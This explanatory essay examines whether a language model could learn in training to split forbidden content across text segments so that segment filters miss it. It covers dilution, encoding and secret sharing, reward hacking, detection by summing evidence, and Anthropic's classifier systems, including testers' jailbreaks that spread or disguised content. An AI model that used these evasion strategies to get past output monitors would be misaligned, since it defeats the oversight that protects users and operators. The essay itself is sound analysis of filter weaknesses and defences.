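# Could a language model learn to spread forbidden content across chunks to evade segment filters?

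## What segment filters are and what a model would have to learn to pass them

Companies that offer a language model to the public often run a second, smaller program beside it, called an output classifier or filter. The filter reads what the model writes and estimates how likely the text is to contain something the operator has forbidden, such as a stranger's medical records or instructions for making a weapon. Filters differ in how much text they read at once. A segment filter reads one contiguous piece of the output at a time, perhaps a sentence or a few paragraphs, and classifies each piece separately.

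A filter that checks each segment separately can miss something the text conveys only as a whole. A person who knows this can try to exploit it. Less obviously, a model could learn to exploit it in training without anyone asking it to. Suppose developers lower a model's score each time a filter flags a segment, because they want the model to learn to leave out forbidden content. The model could avoid the same penalties by keeping the content and arranging it so that every segment passes.

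### Checking text while the model is still writing it

Language models handle text in tokens, short strings of characters that may be a whole word, part of one, or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rough estimate of 75 words per 100 tokens of English. The model writes one token at a time, using the prompt and everything written so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picking one and appending it. When the model writes its ninth segment, its input therefore includes the first eight, whereas the input to a segment filter checking the ninth does not.

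The filter gives each segment a number, usually between 0 and 1, and flags the segment if that number is above a threshold the operator chooses. A low threshold catches more forbidden text but also more innocent text, such as a safety leaflet that mentions overdoses. False alarms become more likely when a filter makes many decisions per answer. If it wrongly flags one harmless segment in a hundred, and the errors are independent, a harmless answer of forty segments has about a one in three chance of being flagged at least once. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a false alarm rate of 7.41% for a filter that gives a verdict after each sentence, counting a safe response as a false alarm if any of its verdicts is wrong. An operator who wants fewer interruptions has to raise the threshold, which lets more mild-looking text pass.

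Segment filters check an answer in pieces, rather than once at the end, mainly so that users don't have to wait for the finished answer. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, a documentation page for developers who add filters to their own products, says that letting every check finish first keeps the user from seeing anything unsafe but makes them wait longer. NVIDIA gives the same reason for checking in pieces, and adds that the delay is worst for long responses. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) names two errors that checking early can cause: stopping a harmless text because its opening looked bad, and stopping a bad text after the user has already read the bad part.

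The other common reason is computation, and the amount needed depends on how the operator builds the filter. A filter that re-reads from the first word every time 32 new tokens arrive runs 200 times on a 6,400-token answer and reads 643,200 tokens in all, about a hundred times the length of the answer. Frost (2026) states in *Withholding the Completing Chunk* that the work of re-reading grows with the square of the length, and timed it on a simple pattern-matching filter. Over 16,384 characters arriving 64 at a time, re-reading took 96.6 milliseconds, against 30.2 for a version that saved its place. When the characters arrived 512 at a time, re-reading was faster, at 12.4 milliseconds against 29.4.

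An operator can avoid most of the quadratic growth in computation while still letting the filter use the earlier text. One way is to check less often. Another is to use a classifier that carries its internal state forward from token to token. Alibaba's Qwen Team built one of these and found that its running time rose almost in proportion to the length of the response (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025).

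A classifier built on a language model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, so a very long output may not fit. OpenAI lists splitting the text into smaller parts as one remedy for inputs that exceed a model's limit.

### Three kinds of filter

As a harmless example, suppose a model knows a secret digit, 7, that its operator has forbidden it to reveal. The model writes a story and mentions in one segment that the digit is odd, in a later one that it is above five, and in a third that it is below eight.

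A segment filter reads each clue alone. The first leaves five candidates, the second four and the third eight, so no single segment gives the digit away, and a filter that reacts only to something close to disclosure passes all three. (Clues of this sort still narrow the field a little. A technique called secret sharing can produce pieces that reveal nothing at all.)

A running-prefix filter scores the output as the model writes it, using everything written so far. When the third clue arrives, the filter has all three, and only 7 fits them. Its weakness is that it has no access to what comes next. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *FreoStream* that filters of this type tend both to block sensitive but innocent passages too early and to miss harm that becomes clear only from the full context.

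An exchange filter reads the output together with the prompt that led to it. The prompt matters when the output is innocuous by itself. For example, the one-word answer "seven" is informative only to a reader who knows the question. The last two types can overlap. The filter that Lenin and colleagues built belongs to both because it reads the prompt and the response so far.

Operators can also let neighbouring segments share some text. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* describes a default setting that checks 200 tokens at a time and carries over 50 from the previous segment, which rejoins sentences split between segments. This does little to catch the three clues, because if they are 300 tokens apart, no window of 250 tokens contains two of them. Frost makes the general point that if the two ends of a pattern can be any distance apart, the pattern will sometimes be longer than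 the overlap, whatever the overlap's length.

A filter may also fail to use text it receives as input. Lenin and colleagues tested an early version of their filter on matched pairs, each with one safe and one unsafe answer to the same prompt. It got only 13.9% of the pairs right, because it had learned to rely on the prompt and largely ignore the answer. The wider input of a running-prefix filter makes it possible to put all three clues together, but the filter might still fail to do so.

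### The reward, and what it pays for

Developers can train a model by imitation, showing it good texts and making those texts more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own attempts, some procedure gives each attempt a score called the reward, and training makes the choices behind high-scoring attempts more likely. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes each new token as an action and the prompt plus the text so far as the situation in which the model acts. The reward typically arrives once, at the end, without marking which tokens earned it, so the model has to discover which sequences score well by trial and error.

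Training pushes a model towards whatever raises its score. This push is called optimisation pressure, and it acts on the score the developers wrote down, which may differ from what they wanted. Reward hacking is when a model scores well without doing what the score was meant to measure. It can go on for a long time. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) mentions a reward that rose for 1,302 training steps while accuracy fell.

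The reward at issue here has two parts. Cut a text $y$ into segments $s_1, \dots, s_n$. Let $U(y)$ stand for the usefulness of the whole text, $f(s_i)$ for the filter's score on one segment, $\tau$ for the threshold and $\lambda$ for the penalty per flag. Then

$$R(y) = U(y) - \lambda \cdot \#\{\, i : f(s_i) \ge \tau \,\},$$

where the second term simply counts the flagged segments. Usefulness belongs to the whole and the penalty belongs to the pieces.

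In an invented scoring scheme for the same story, a well-written story earns 10 points for usefulness and each flag subtracts 6. The model can state the digit openly, which draws one flag, or it can pass the filter by omission, dilution or encoding. Omission leaves the digit out. Dilution spreads readable content so thinly that no segment reaches the threshold; the three clues do this, and working them in lowers the quality score by one point. Encoding puts the content in a form that the filter does not recognise but the intended reader can decode. In this example, the reader knows that the length of the story's first word gives the digit, and the awkward opening subtracts 2 points. The last two columns differ in whether the usefulness grader adds points for learning the digit.

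| Strategy | Flags | Quality lost | Reward if the digit earns nothing | Reward if the digit earns 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open statement | 1 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Omission | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Dilution | 0 | 1 | 9 | 14 |
| Encoding | 0 | 2 | 8 | 13 |

If the digit earns nothing, omitting it scores highest whatever the other numbers are, as long as hiding it lowers quality at all. If the digit earns 5, both ways of hiding it score higher than omitting it. In general, if the content earns $b$ and hiding it lowers quality by $c$, hiding beats omission whenever $b > c$. The penalty $\lambda$ does not affect this comparison. Raising it from 6 to 60 would push the score for the open statement far below zero but leave the other three rows unchanged, so a developer would not reduce evasion by raising the penalty.

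Forbidden content is rewarded through $U$, though no sensible developer intends this. A grader that rewards complete answers will also reward them for questions the model should not have answered fully, unless something in the grading prevents it.

At least one model has learned to pass a filter by omission. The Qwen Team rewarded a small model only for passing their filter, giving it 1 if the filter classified both its reasoning and its answer as safe and 0 otherwise. On a test set of mostly harmful requests, refusals rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. When the team added a score for helpfulness and a penalty for refusing, refusals dropped to 5.3%, while two outside judges rated 98.1% and 86.5% of the answers safe. The filter read whole responses, so the experiment didn't directly test segment filters. It does show how quickly a model learns the easiest way to pass a filter, and how much the rest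 of the reward affects which way is easiest.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward used in training GPT-5 that multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1, instead of subtracting a penalty as the formula above does. With subtraction, enough usefulness can outweigh the penalty; in the story, a digit worth 7 points would make even the open statement score higher than omission. With multiplication, a safety score of zero makes the whole reward zero. Both scores also take the prompt and the complete final answer as input, so the three clues would be scored together. The helpfulness score gives credit for a well-explained refusal that offers alternatives, which in effect rewards omission.

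### Four conditions for learning to hide

For training to teach a model dilution or encoding, four things have to hold together.

A model can learn to pass a segment filter only if the filter's verdicts affect its training. If an operator adds the filter only after training, the verdicts put no pressure on the model because they never change its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Verdicts can affect training directly, through the reward, or indirectly, as when developers discard flagged outputs and train the next model on the rest. Pressure on one kind of text can also affect another. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports in its abstract that penalizing only a model's answer can still make the reasoning it writes beforehand look safer than it is.

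Training has to reward the forbidden content, for the reason given in the table. The reward may come from a grader who likes complete answers, or from a task that the model cannot finish without writing the content somewhere.

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model actually produces, so the model must first produce a passing strategy by chance. If one attempt in ten thousand dilutes the content well enough, a run of 100,000 attempts will almost certainly include some that pass. If the rate is one in ten million, the chance of seeing even one is about 1%. A penalty proportional to the filter's raw score makes dilution easier to learn because it rewards each small step towards more diluted content, whereas a pass/fail flag treats a segment just over the threshold the same as a blatant one. Encoding is harder to learn in small steps, since half a code usually conveys nothing.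 Experimenters sometimes make learning easier by rewarding partial success. In one experiment in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026), the model received credit for each correctly hidden position. The paper acknowledges that a realistic reward would score only the final outcome and leave the model to discover that hiding anything was useful.

Some reader must also be able to recover the content. Research on steganography, the hiding of messages in text that appears to carry none, involves three parties. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) calls them the sender, the receiver and the auditor. Here the model is the sender and the filter is the auditor. The receiver could be a user, the grader of usefulness, a second model, or the same model a few hundred tokens later. Any attentive reader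 of the whole text can recover diluted content, but encoded content requires a shared convention. A grader who cannot decode the text cannot reward what is in it, and the encoding row in the table then drops from 13 points to 8. A convention is easier to establish when one model is both sender and receiver. As *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought...* (2025) points out, reinforcement learning can teach a model to write a code and to act on it at the same time.

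### Trained habits and prompted tricks

A person can also tell a model to split or disguise an answer. This is a form of jailbreak, an attempt to get round a model's restrictions through prompting. The Qwen Team apply that label only to what users type, not to what models write. Most of the four conditions then no longer apply, because the person supplies the strategy and knows how to read the result, so training doesn't have to find the strategy and no reward has to reinforce it. Anything the model learns in such a conversation ends with the conversation, whereas a habit acquired in training would show up for users who never asked for it and might not notice it.

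Successful jailbreaks are therefore weak evidence about training. They show that a model can spread or encode content when asked. That makes it more plausible that the model would sometimes do so unasked during training, but we can't tell from the jailbreak itself how much more plausible.

The two cases overlap when developers train models on jailbreak prompts to make them resist such prompts. The training set for the Qwen Team's experiment included adversarial requests of this kind. If one of these prompts tells the model to scatter its answer over several paragraphs, the run contains an example of dilution that the model didn't have to discover by chance, and a reward that flags only single segments would reinforce it.

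## A secret split into pieces: what a segment filter cannot detect

Each of the three clues in the story about the secret digit reveals a little on its own. In 1979 the cryptographers Adi Shamir and George Blakley independently published methods of threshold secret sharing, which split a secret into pieces that reveal nothing about it until enough of them are combined. This limits what a segment filter can detect, and improving the filter cannot remove that limit.

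### Shares that reveal nothing

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with eleven scientists who want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. This would take 462 padlocks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir's arithmetic alternative, a $(k, n)$ threshold scheme, turns a secret into $n$ pieces, or shares. Anyone with $k$ of them can easily compute the secret, while for anyone with $k-1$ or fewer, every possible value remains equally likely. The textbook chapter *Secret Sharing* describes a real use in DNSSEC, a system that protects internet addresses from forgery. Seven people in different places each keep a smart card with one piece of the DNSSEC master key, and any five of them can rebuild it.

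The simplest kind of scheme needs all the shares to recover the secret. *A short introduction to secret sharing from linear codes* (Karpman, 2023) builds one by drawing every share but the last at random, then choosing the last so that the shares add up to the secret. If the secret is a digit, the addition is modulo 10, so only the last digit of the total has to match. To split 7 into three shares, for example, we draw two random digits, say 4 and 9. They add up to 13, so the third share has to be 4, which makes the total 17.

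Now take away the third share. Someone who has only the 4 and the 9 has a total ending in 3, and every secret is still possible:

| Secret digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third share that would give it | 7 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Nothing favours one column over another. The first two shares are random digits whatever the secret is, so each of the 100 possible pairs turns up one time in 100. The same goes for any other pair. The first and third shares, 4 and 4, add up to 8, and the missing second share could turn that into any digit. In symbols, for any two shares $S_i$ and $S_j$, any digits $a$ and $b$, and any secret $d$,

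$$P(S_i = a,\ S_j = b \mid D = d) = \tfrac{1}{100}.$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain $d$, so seeing two shares can't change anyone's estimate of the secret. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance that the secret was 7 should still think so after seeing them. The same is true of one share, with 1/10 in place of 1/100.

Shamir's scheme can recover a secret without every share. To make any two of three shares enough, the scheme uses the secret as the height at $x = 0$ of a line with a random slope. Working modulo 11, with a secret of 7 and a slope of 3, the line $7 + 3x$ has heights 10, 2 and 5 at $x = 1, 2, 3$. Any two of these points determine the line, and so the secret. If only one point is known, exactly one line passes through it for each possible secret. Higher thresholds use curves instead of lines.

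### What this means for a filter

Suppose the model writes the first 4 into one segment of its story, the 9 into another and the last 4 into a third, and nothing else in the text depends on the secret. The filter scores each segment on its own. Each of these segments has the same distribution whether the secret is 7 or 2, so its score does too, and no threshold can separate the two cases. More training data, a larger classifier or full knowledge of the scheme wouldn't help. Karpman's analysis even allows the adversary unlimited computing power. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove a different kind of limit in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. It applies even to filters that read the prompt and the whole answer, but it depends on cryptographic assumptions and on the filter having limited computing time.

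The same reasoning applies to a penalty in training. If the reward subtracts a fixed amount for each flagged segment, the average penalty depends only on each segment's own probability of being flagged, and the secret doesn't affect any of those probabilities. Training therefore penalises a story that carries shares of the digit exactly as much, on average, as the same story with three meaningless random digits. The three verdicts together can still depend slightly on the secret. If the filter flagged only zeros, for example, all three shares would pass 72 times in 100 when the secret is 0 and 73 times in 100 when it is any other digit.

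### What the proof leaves out

The proof compares shares of one secret with shares of another, not with ordinary writing. A filter could still notice the shares, because stories rarely contain random digits. Longer secrets are easier to notice, since each share has to be about as long as the secret. Splitting a paragraph three ways produces three paragraphs of random characters, which a filter could flag as gibberish whatever they encode. To avoid this, a model would have to make the shares look like prose, and how far it could do so depends on how much hidden information ordinary text can carry.

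The first two shares must also be truly random. If a model picked 4 and 9 every time, the third share would be a fixed code for the secret, with 4 standing for 7 and 9 for 2, and a filter trained on enough labelled examples could learn to decode the secret from that segment alone. A milder preference, say for odd digits, would leak less.

Whoever recombines the shares, whether a person or a program, must know which numbers matter, what to do with them and, in Shamir's scheme, which share is which. This makes sharing a form of encoding, since even an attentive reader would have no reason to add up 4, 9 and 4. The shares must also be far enough apart, because the guarantee covers only segments that contain fewer than $k$ of them. A filter that reads more of the text at once may receive all three shares, and adding them gives the digit.

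None of this shows whether training would lead a model to use secret sharing. Like other codes, secret sharing is hard to learn in small steps, because getting two of the three shares right earns no reward. If a grader happened to add up the digits in stories, three random digits would give the right answer one time in ten, often enough for a model to learn from. Without such a grader, secret sharing earns no more reward than leaving the secret out.

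### Weak evidence in every segment

Dilution is easier to learn, and also easier to catch. *Secret Sharing* uses it as an example of how not to split a secret: if someone chops 500 bits into five pieces of 100, each piece gives away a fifth of the secret. A filter can add up what leaks from each segment, provided it has a suitable scale. The usual choice is the log-likelihood ratio. For a segment $s_i$ it is

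$$\ell_i = \ln \frac{P(s_i \mid \text{forbidden content present})}{P(s_i \mid \text{harmless text})}.$$

A value of 0.5 means that the segment is about 1.65 times as likely to appear in a text with forbidden content as in a harmless one. A value of 3 means that it is about 20 times as likely, and a negative value means that it is more likely to appear in a harmless text.

If a text has twenty independent segments, each with a log-likelihood ratio (natural log) of 0.5 in favor of forbidden content, a filter that checks each segment separately against an alarm level of 3 never raises an alarm. A filter that keeps a running sum reaches 3 at the sixth segment. By the end the sum is 10, which means the text is about 22,000 times as probable with forbidden content as without it.

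The example is mild, since segments scoring just under 3 would also pass a segment filter, and twenty of them would total nearly 60. With a running sum, the whole text must stay below 3 however long it is, so twenty segments must average less than 0.15.

Summing the evidence from each segment doesn't help against secret sharing. A single share is equally probable whatever the secret is, so it provides no evidence for one digit over another, and the total over twenty shares scored this way is still zero.

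### What summing costs

The sum can also reach the alarm level by chance on harmless text. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) uses a result by the mathematician Jean Ville that limits how often this happens. If the likelihood ratios are exact, the probability that their running product ever reaches $1/\alpha$ on harmless text is at most $\alpha$, however many times the filter checks. An alarm level of 3 corresponds to a product of about 20, so at most about 5% of harmless answers set off the alarm. If the filter instead ran twenty separate checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, as many as 64% of harmless answers could set it off.

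One in 20 is still far too many for a service with millions of users. A stricter limit means a higher alarm level, and the filter then needs more diluted segments to reach it:

| Harmless answers that set off the alarm, at most | Alarm level | Segments needed at 0.5 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 3.0 | 6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 14 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 19 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 28 |

With the strictest limit in the table, the twenty-segment text would pass.

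A harmless opening also delays detection. Suppose ten harmless segments come first and contribute −0.5 each. The sum is then −5 when the diluted content begins, and it takes sixteen more segments to reach 3 instead of six. CUSUM (cumulative sum) avoids this delay by taking the largest sum over all possible starting points, so a harmless opening no longer offsets later evidence. *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024) gives the approximate delay as the alarm level divided by the average evidence per item, which here is 3 / 0.5, or six segments again. But CUSUM raises more false alarms. According to *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022), an alarm level of $\ln \gamma$ gives an average of at least $\gamma$ items between false alarms. A level of 3 therefore guarantees an average of only about 20 segments, the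 length of a single answer in the example.

Real filters have to estimate the likelihood ratios, and errors too small to matter in one segment add up over many. If a filter gives +0.1 to each segment of a harmless chemistry lesson when the correct value is negative, the sum reaches 3 after thirty segments.

Sadhuka and colleagues measured how much this matters in a different setting, where a second model scored each step an AI agent took and the aim was to stop runs heading for a wrong answer. On one question-answering dataset, they set a limit of 40% on the share of successful runs stopped by mistake. Stopping every run whose raw score fell below 0.4 stopped 60% of the successful runs. A variant of Ville's rule, applied to estimated ratios, stopped 41%. Their own method, which sets the alarm level based on how high the estimated ratio climbed in known successful runs, stopped 31% and caught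 78% of the failing runs. The method needs labelled examples, and a stricter limit requires more of them. By their formula, an operator needs about 3,000 harmless answers for calibration to be 95% confident that no more than one harmless answer in 1,000 sets off the alarm.

Filter developers have also worried about the opposite problem, in which a few alarming words in an expert's harmless text outweigh everything else. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations as it writes. It trains a probe on the average of its eight highest-scoring windows of 16 tokens, so that one spike is not enough. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe caught 35.55% more harmful exchanges, in relative terms, than strong earlier probes. But averaging doesn't accumulate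 weak evidence as summing does. Eight windows that each score 0.5 still average 0.5, and so does the moving average that the probe uses once it is running. The probe might still detect diluted content, because the activations it reads already reflect the earlier text.

### When segments depend on one another

The calculation so far treats the segments as independent, but pieces of one text rarely are. Sadhuka and colleagues say the same of the scores in their setting. Suppose that one in five harmless stories is about a mathematician and has numbers in every segment, as does one in three stories that hide the digit. Numbers are then about 1.65 times as common in the stories that hide the digit, which is worth 0.5 units of evidence. A filter that adds 0.5 for each segment with numbers reaches 10 by the end of a twenty-segment story. The correct total is 0.5, because all twenty segments reflect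 the same fact about the plot. One in five harmless stories would set off the alarm, four times as many as a level of 3 is supposed to allow.

Statisticians have worked out how much evidence remains in such cases using e-values, which are non-negative numbers that average at most 1 when the innocent explanation is true. Likelihood ratios are one example. *E-values* (2019) shows that independent e-values can be multiplied, which is the same as adding their logarithms. When nothing is known about how they depend on one another, *Merging sequential e-values via martingales* (2020) reports that the plain average is essentially the best rule that treats them all alike. The average of twenty ratios of 1.65 is 1.65, so in the worst case twenty segments provide no more evidence than one.

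Multiplying doesn't strictly require full independence, as *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) points out. It is enough to judge each segment in light of those before it. In the story about the mathematician, the first segment with numbers counts for 0.5 and later ones add nothing, because by then numbers are expected whether or not the story hides a digit. A filter can do this only if it keeps some record of the earlier segments, or at least of their scores.

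Dependence can also make the evidence in the whole text greater than the sum of its parts. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, define a measure of leakage that builds up over several answers, and it works equally well for segments. Let $p$ be the reader's belief in the correct answer beforehand and $p'$ the belief after reading everything so far. The leakage is

$$p' \log \frac{p'}{p}.$$

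They multiply by $p'$ so that a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 counts for more than a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, which has the same ratio. For a reader who starts with all ten digits equally likely, the three clues leak 0.20, 0.33 and 0.04 bits when read separately, for a total of 0.57. Read together, they leak 3.32 bits, which is enough to identify the digit. Multiplying by $p'$ accounts for part of the difference, but without it the separate clues would still total only 2.64 bits.

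Glukhov and colleagues also prove an upper bound for a safeguard that limits the leakage of each answer without considering earlier answers, much as a segment filter treats segments. If the limit is $\epsilon$ per answer, the expected leakage over $k$ answers is at most $k\epsilon$ plus a term for the dependence between them. When the answers are independent given the truth, that term is zero and the bound is $k\epsilon$. Each of the shares 4, 9 and 4 leaks nothing on its own, so $k\epsilon$ is zero and all 3.32 bits come from the dependence term. Even a filter that held every segment to zero leakage would therefore put no limit on what the whole text reveals.

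## How much of the text do deployed filters read?

How much a model could gain by spreading content across segments depends on how many filters check each segment in isolation. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has described two generations of its filters in detail, and both read much more than one segment at a time.

### Anthropic's 2025 system

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two filters that guard a Claude model against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An input classifier reads the user's prompt. An output classifier reads the answer while the model writes it and, after each token, estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer at that token. Both classifiers are language models trained on examples that another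 language model wrote to fit a list of permitted and forbidden topics, the "constitution" of the title.

The output classifier is a running-prefix filter and doesn't receive the prompt. To make up for this, Sharma and colleagues trained the input classifier to block prompts that try to establish a code, or that ask for an answer nobody could understand without the prompt.

Reading whole answers is affordable partly because answers are short. In 1,000 exchanges that the team sampled from Anthropic's chat service, answers averaged 607 tokens and inputs 19,323. A segment filter with NVIDIA's default settings would cut a 607-token answer into four overlapping pieces. The team estimated that the two classifiers together added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

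A running-prefix filter has to stop harmful text before the user reads it. To test this, the team took 10,000 answers that a model had given to simulated attacks about chemical weapons. The system blocked 96.70% of them. For each answer blocked by the output classifier, the team had another language model judge whether the text up to the token where the score first crossed the threshold, which a user would have seen, was already harmful. The judge found harmful text in 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts. That figure covers only answers that the filter eventually stopped. Text diluted enough never to reach the threshold would count among the 3.30% that the system didn't block, along with any harmless answers.

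How quickly a filter acts also depends on the software around it. In an earlier trial of a prototype, an implementation error let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a single prompting method that would work on nearly all the forbidden questions, but none found one that got past the classifiers themselves. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it far too strict for real use. A later version, with a narrower list of forbidden topics, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points.

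Sharma and colleagues also measured what each classifier contributed. On a sample of prompts from the trial, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with safety training but no classifiers. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it further to 0.5%. Most of the protection thus came from the input classifier, which reads the prompt. People usually have to ask for a disguised answer, and the input classifier can catch that request. But a model that had learned in training to disguise its answers might do so in response to ordinary prompts. The input classifier would then have nothing to flag, and the protection would depend on the output classifier.

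### What disguise costs the model

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's further tests of the system, testers got past it by spreading forbidden content over a longer text or by disguising the content. The researchers also measured how much such attacks impair the model's performance on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but its accuracy fell to 32.3% and 49% under two of the attacks.

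With four options per question, guessing would score 25%. The first attack therefore removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half. In the reward comparison from the story about the secret digit, hiding content is better than omitting it only if the content adds more reward than the model loses through lower quality. Losses of this size would make omission the better strategy in many cases.

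These figures may not apply directly to a trained model. Both attacks scattered the question as well as disguising the answer, so some of the loss may come from having to piece the question together, which a model that hides content on its own would not have to do. The model was also following an unfamiliar instruction. Training that rewarded correct answers in disguised form would probably reduce the loss, though we can't tell from the test by how much. Dilution in plain language, like the three clues, may also reduce performance less than either attack. Cunningham and colleagues put more weight on the gap between the two results. They argue that if one attack reduces performance so much less than another, attackers can probably find others that reduce it even less.

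### Reading the prompt and the answer together

The remedy in the 2026 paper is an exchange classifier, which first reads the prompt alone, as the old input classifier did. Then, as the model writes, the classifier reads each new batch of tokens together with the whole conversation up to that point. The team didn't need to train a new classifier, because they found that the existing input classifier worked well when they gave it the answer too. Running it took about 50% more compute than running the old pair of classifiers, because a larger model now read the output.

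To compare the systems, Anthropic paid testers to look for jailbreaks that worked on eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the eight with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one, which is a little less than half as many per query. Four of the attacks on the old system worked on all eight questions, and testers reported that each took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours.

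The numbers are small, though. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have turned up about four vulnerabilities, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about one time in five. The systems also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the old classifiers and Claude Opus 4 for the new one. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because the earlier work had found that a system's resistance depends mainly on its classifiers. But their comparison also replaced the classifier that read the output with a larger model, so some of the improvement may come from the classifier's size and not from its access to the prompt.

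Access to the prompt should help a filter most when the prompt explains the disguise. If a user tells the model to replace certain words with harmless ones, a filter that reads the instruction can interpret the answer. A code learned in training would be stored in the model's weights, and no prompt would explain it. The exchange classifier's better results are therefore weak evidence about learned codes. They are more relevant to learned dilution, because the classifier reads the whole answer so far and has all three clues available to combine.

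### A cheap filter in front of an expensive one

A filter that reads everything must use little enough computation to be practical on every conversation. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the computation with a two-stage cascade. A small classifier reads all exchanges and sends the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a larger classifier for a decision. A first-stage false alarm uses some extra computation but doesn't interrupt the user, so the team could set a low threshold for that stage. In the final version, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first stage is a probe on the guarded model's internal activations. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system combined the two scores for those exchanges with roughly equal weight.

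| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries by testers | Cost, with the old pair at 100 | Ordinary traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system thus uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier. Its flag rate was 0.05% over a month of real traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026. The paper compares this with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for the old system, but the reconstruction of that system in the table flagged only 0.073%, so reading the prompt and answer together can't explain most of the drop.

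Together, the three newer systems had 8 serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. At the old rate, they would have had 18 or 19. This makes luck a less likely explanation for the improvement, although the questions and the bounty terms changed between trials. With much effort and automated tools, expert testers outside the bounty programme still found universal jailbreaks for the version of the cascade without a probe.

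In a cascade, the larger classifier reads only the text that the small first-stage classifier flags. If the small one doesn't flag a diluted text, the cascade misses it, however good the larger one might be at combining the clues.

### A window of scores is not a window of text

The probe in Anthropic's final system averages its scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens in training. This might sound like a segment filter with very short segments, but the window applies to the scores, each of which can depend on all the earlier text. Let $\psi_t$ be the activations of the guarded model at token $t$, the numbers it computes on the way to choosing the next token. The probe multiplies them by learned weights $w$, adds a constant $b$, and averages the results:

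$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16} \sum_{k=0}^{15} \left( w^\top \psi_{t-k} + b \right).$$

The guarded model computes $\psi_t$ from the prompt and every token up to $t$. Suppose the story's three clues are 300 tokens apart. When the model writes the third clue, the 16-token window contains no words from the first two, but the activations in it may still reflect them. The activations may even represent the digit itself, since the model's word choices depend on it. A separate classifier given only the text of those 16 tokens would not have access to these activations.

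Averaging keeps one odd token from setting off an alarm. Once the probe is in use, Cunningham and colleagues replace the window with a moving average that gives older scores less and less weight, because this average requires storing only one number. They also calculate that the probe for an open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

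On about 7,000 attempted jailbreaks, a probe of this kind did almost as well as the larger of the two classifiers from the first cascade. Combining the probe with that classifier worked better than using either alone, apparently because they made different mistakes.

The probe can use earlier text only if the activations contain the relevant information and the probe has been trained to recognize it. The second condition is harder to meet for diluted content, because each training example has one label for the whole exchange, even if most of the text is harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give the most weight in training to the tokens with the highest averaged scores, so that the probe can rate a harmless opening as harmless without a penalty. This suits an answer that turns harmful partway through. If no stretch of a harmful text stands out, the weights become nearly equal, and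 training pushes the probe to rate every part as harmful, including parts that would be harmless in other contexts.

### Other filters that score every token

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard Stream, the filter that carries its internal state forward from token to token, labels each token safe, controversial or unsafe. It flags an answer only when two tokens in a row are labeled controversial or unsafe, so that a single mislabeled token doesn't stop the text. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* rates it about two points less accurate than the version that reads finished answers, on a 100-point scale that combines missed harm and false alarms.

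To test whether the filter reacts at the right place, the Qwen Team had people mark the sentence where each of 813 answers first became unsafe or controversial. The filter's first flag fell within that sentence almost 86% of the time. Detection was harder in 569 samples that included the model's reasoning as well as its answer, where the filter detected the unsafe content within 128 tokens about two-thirds of the time.

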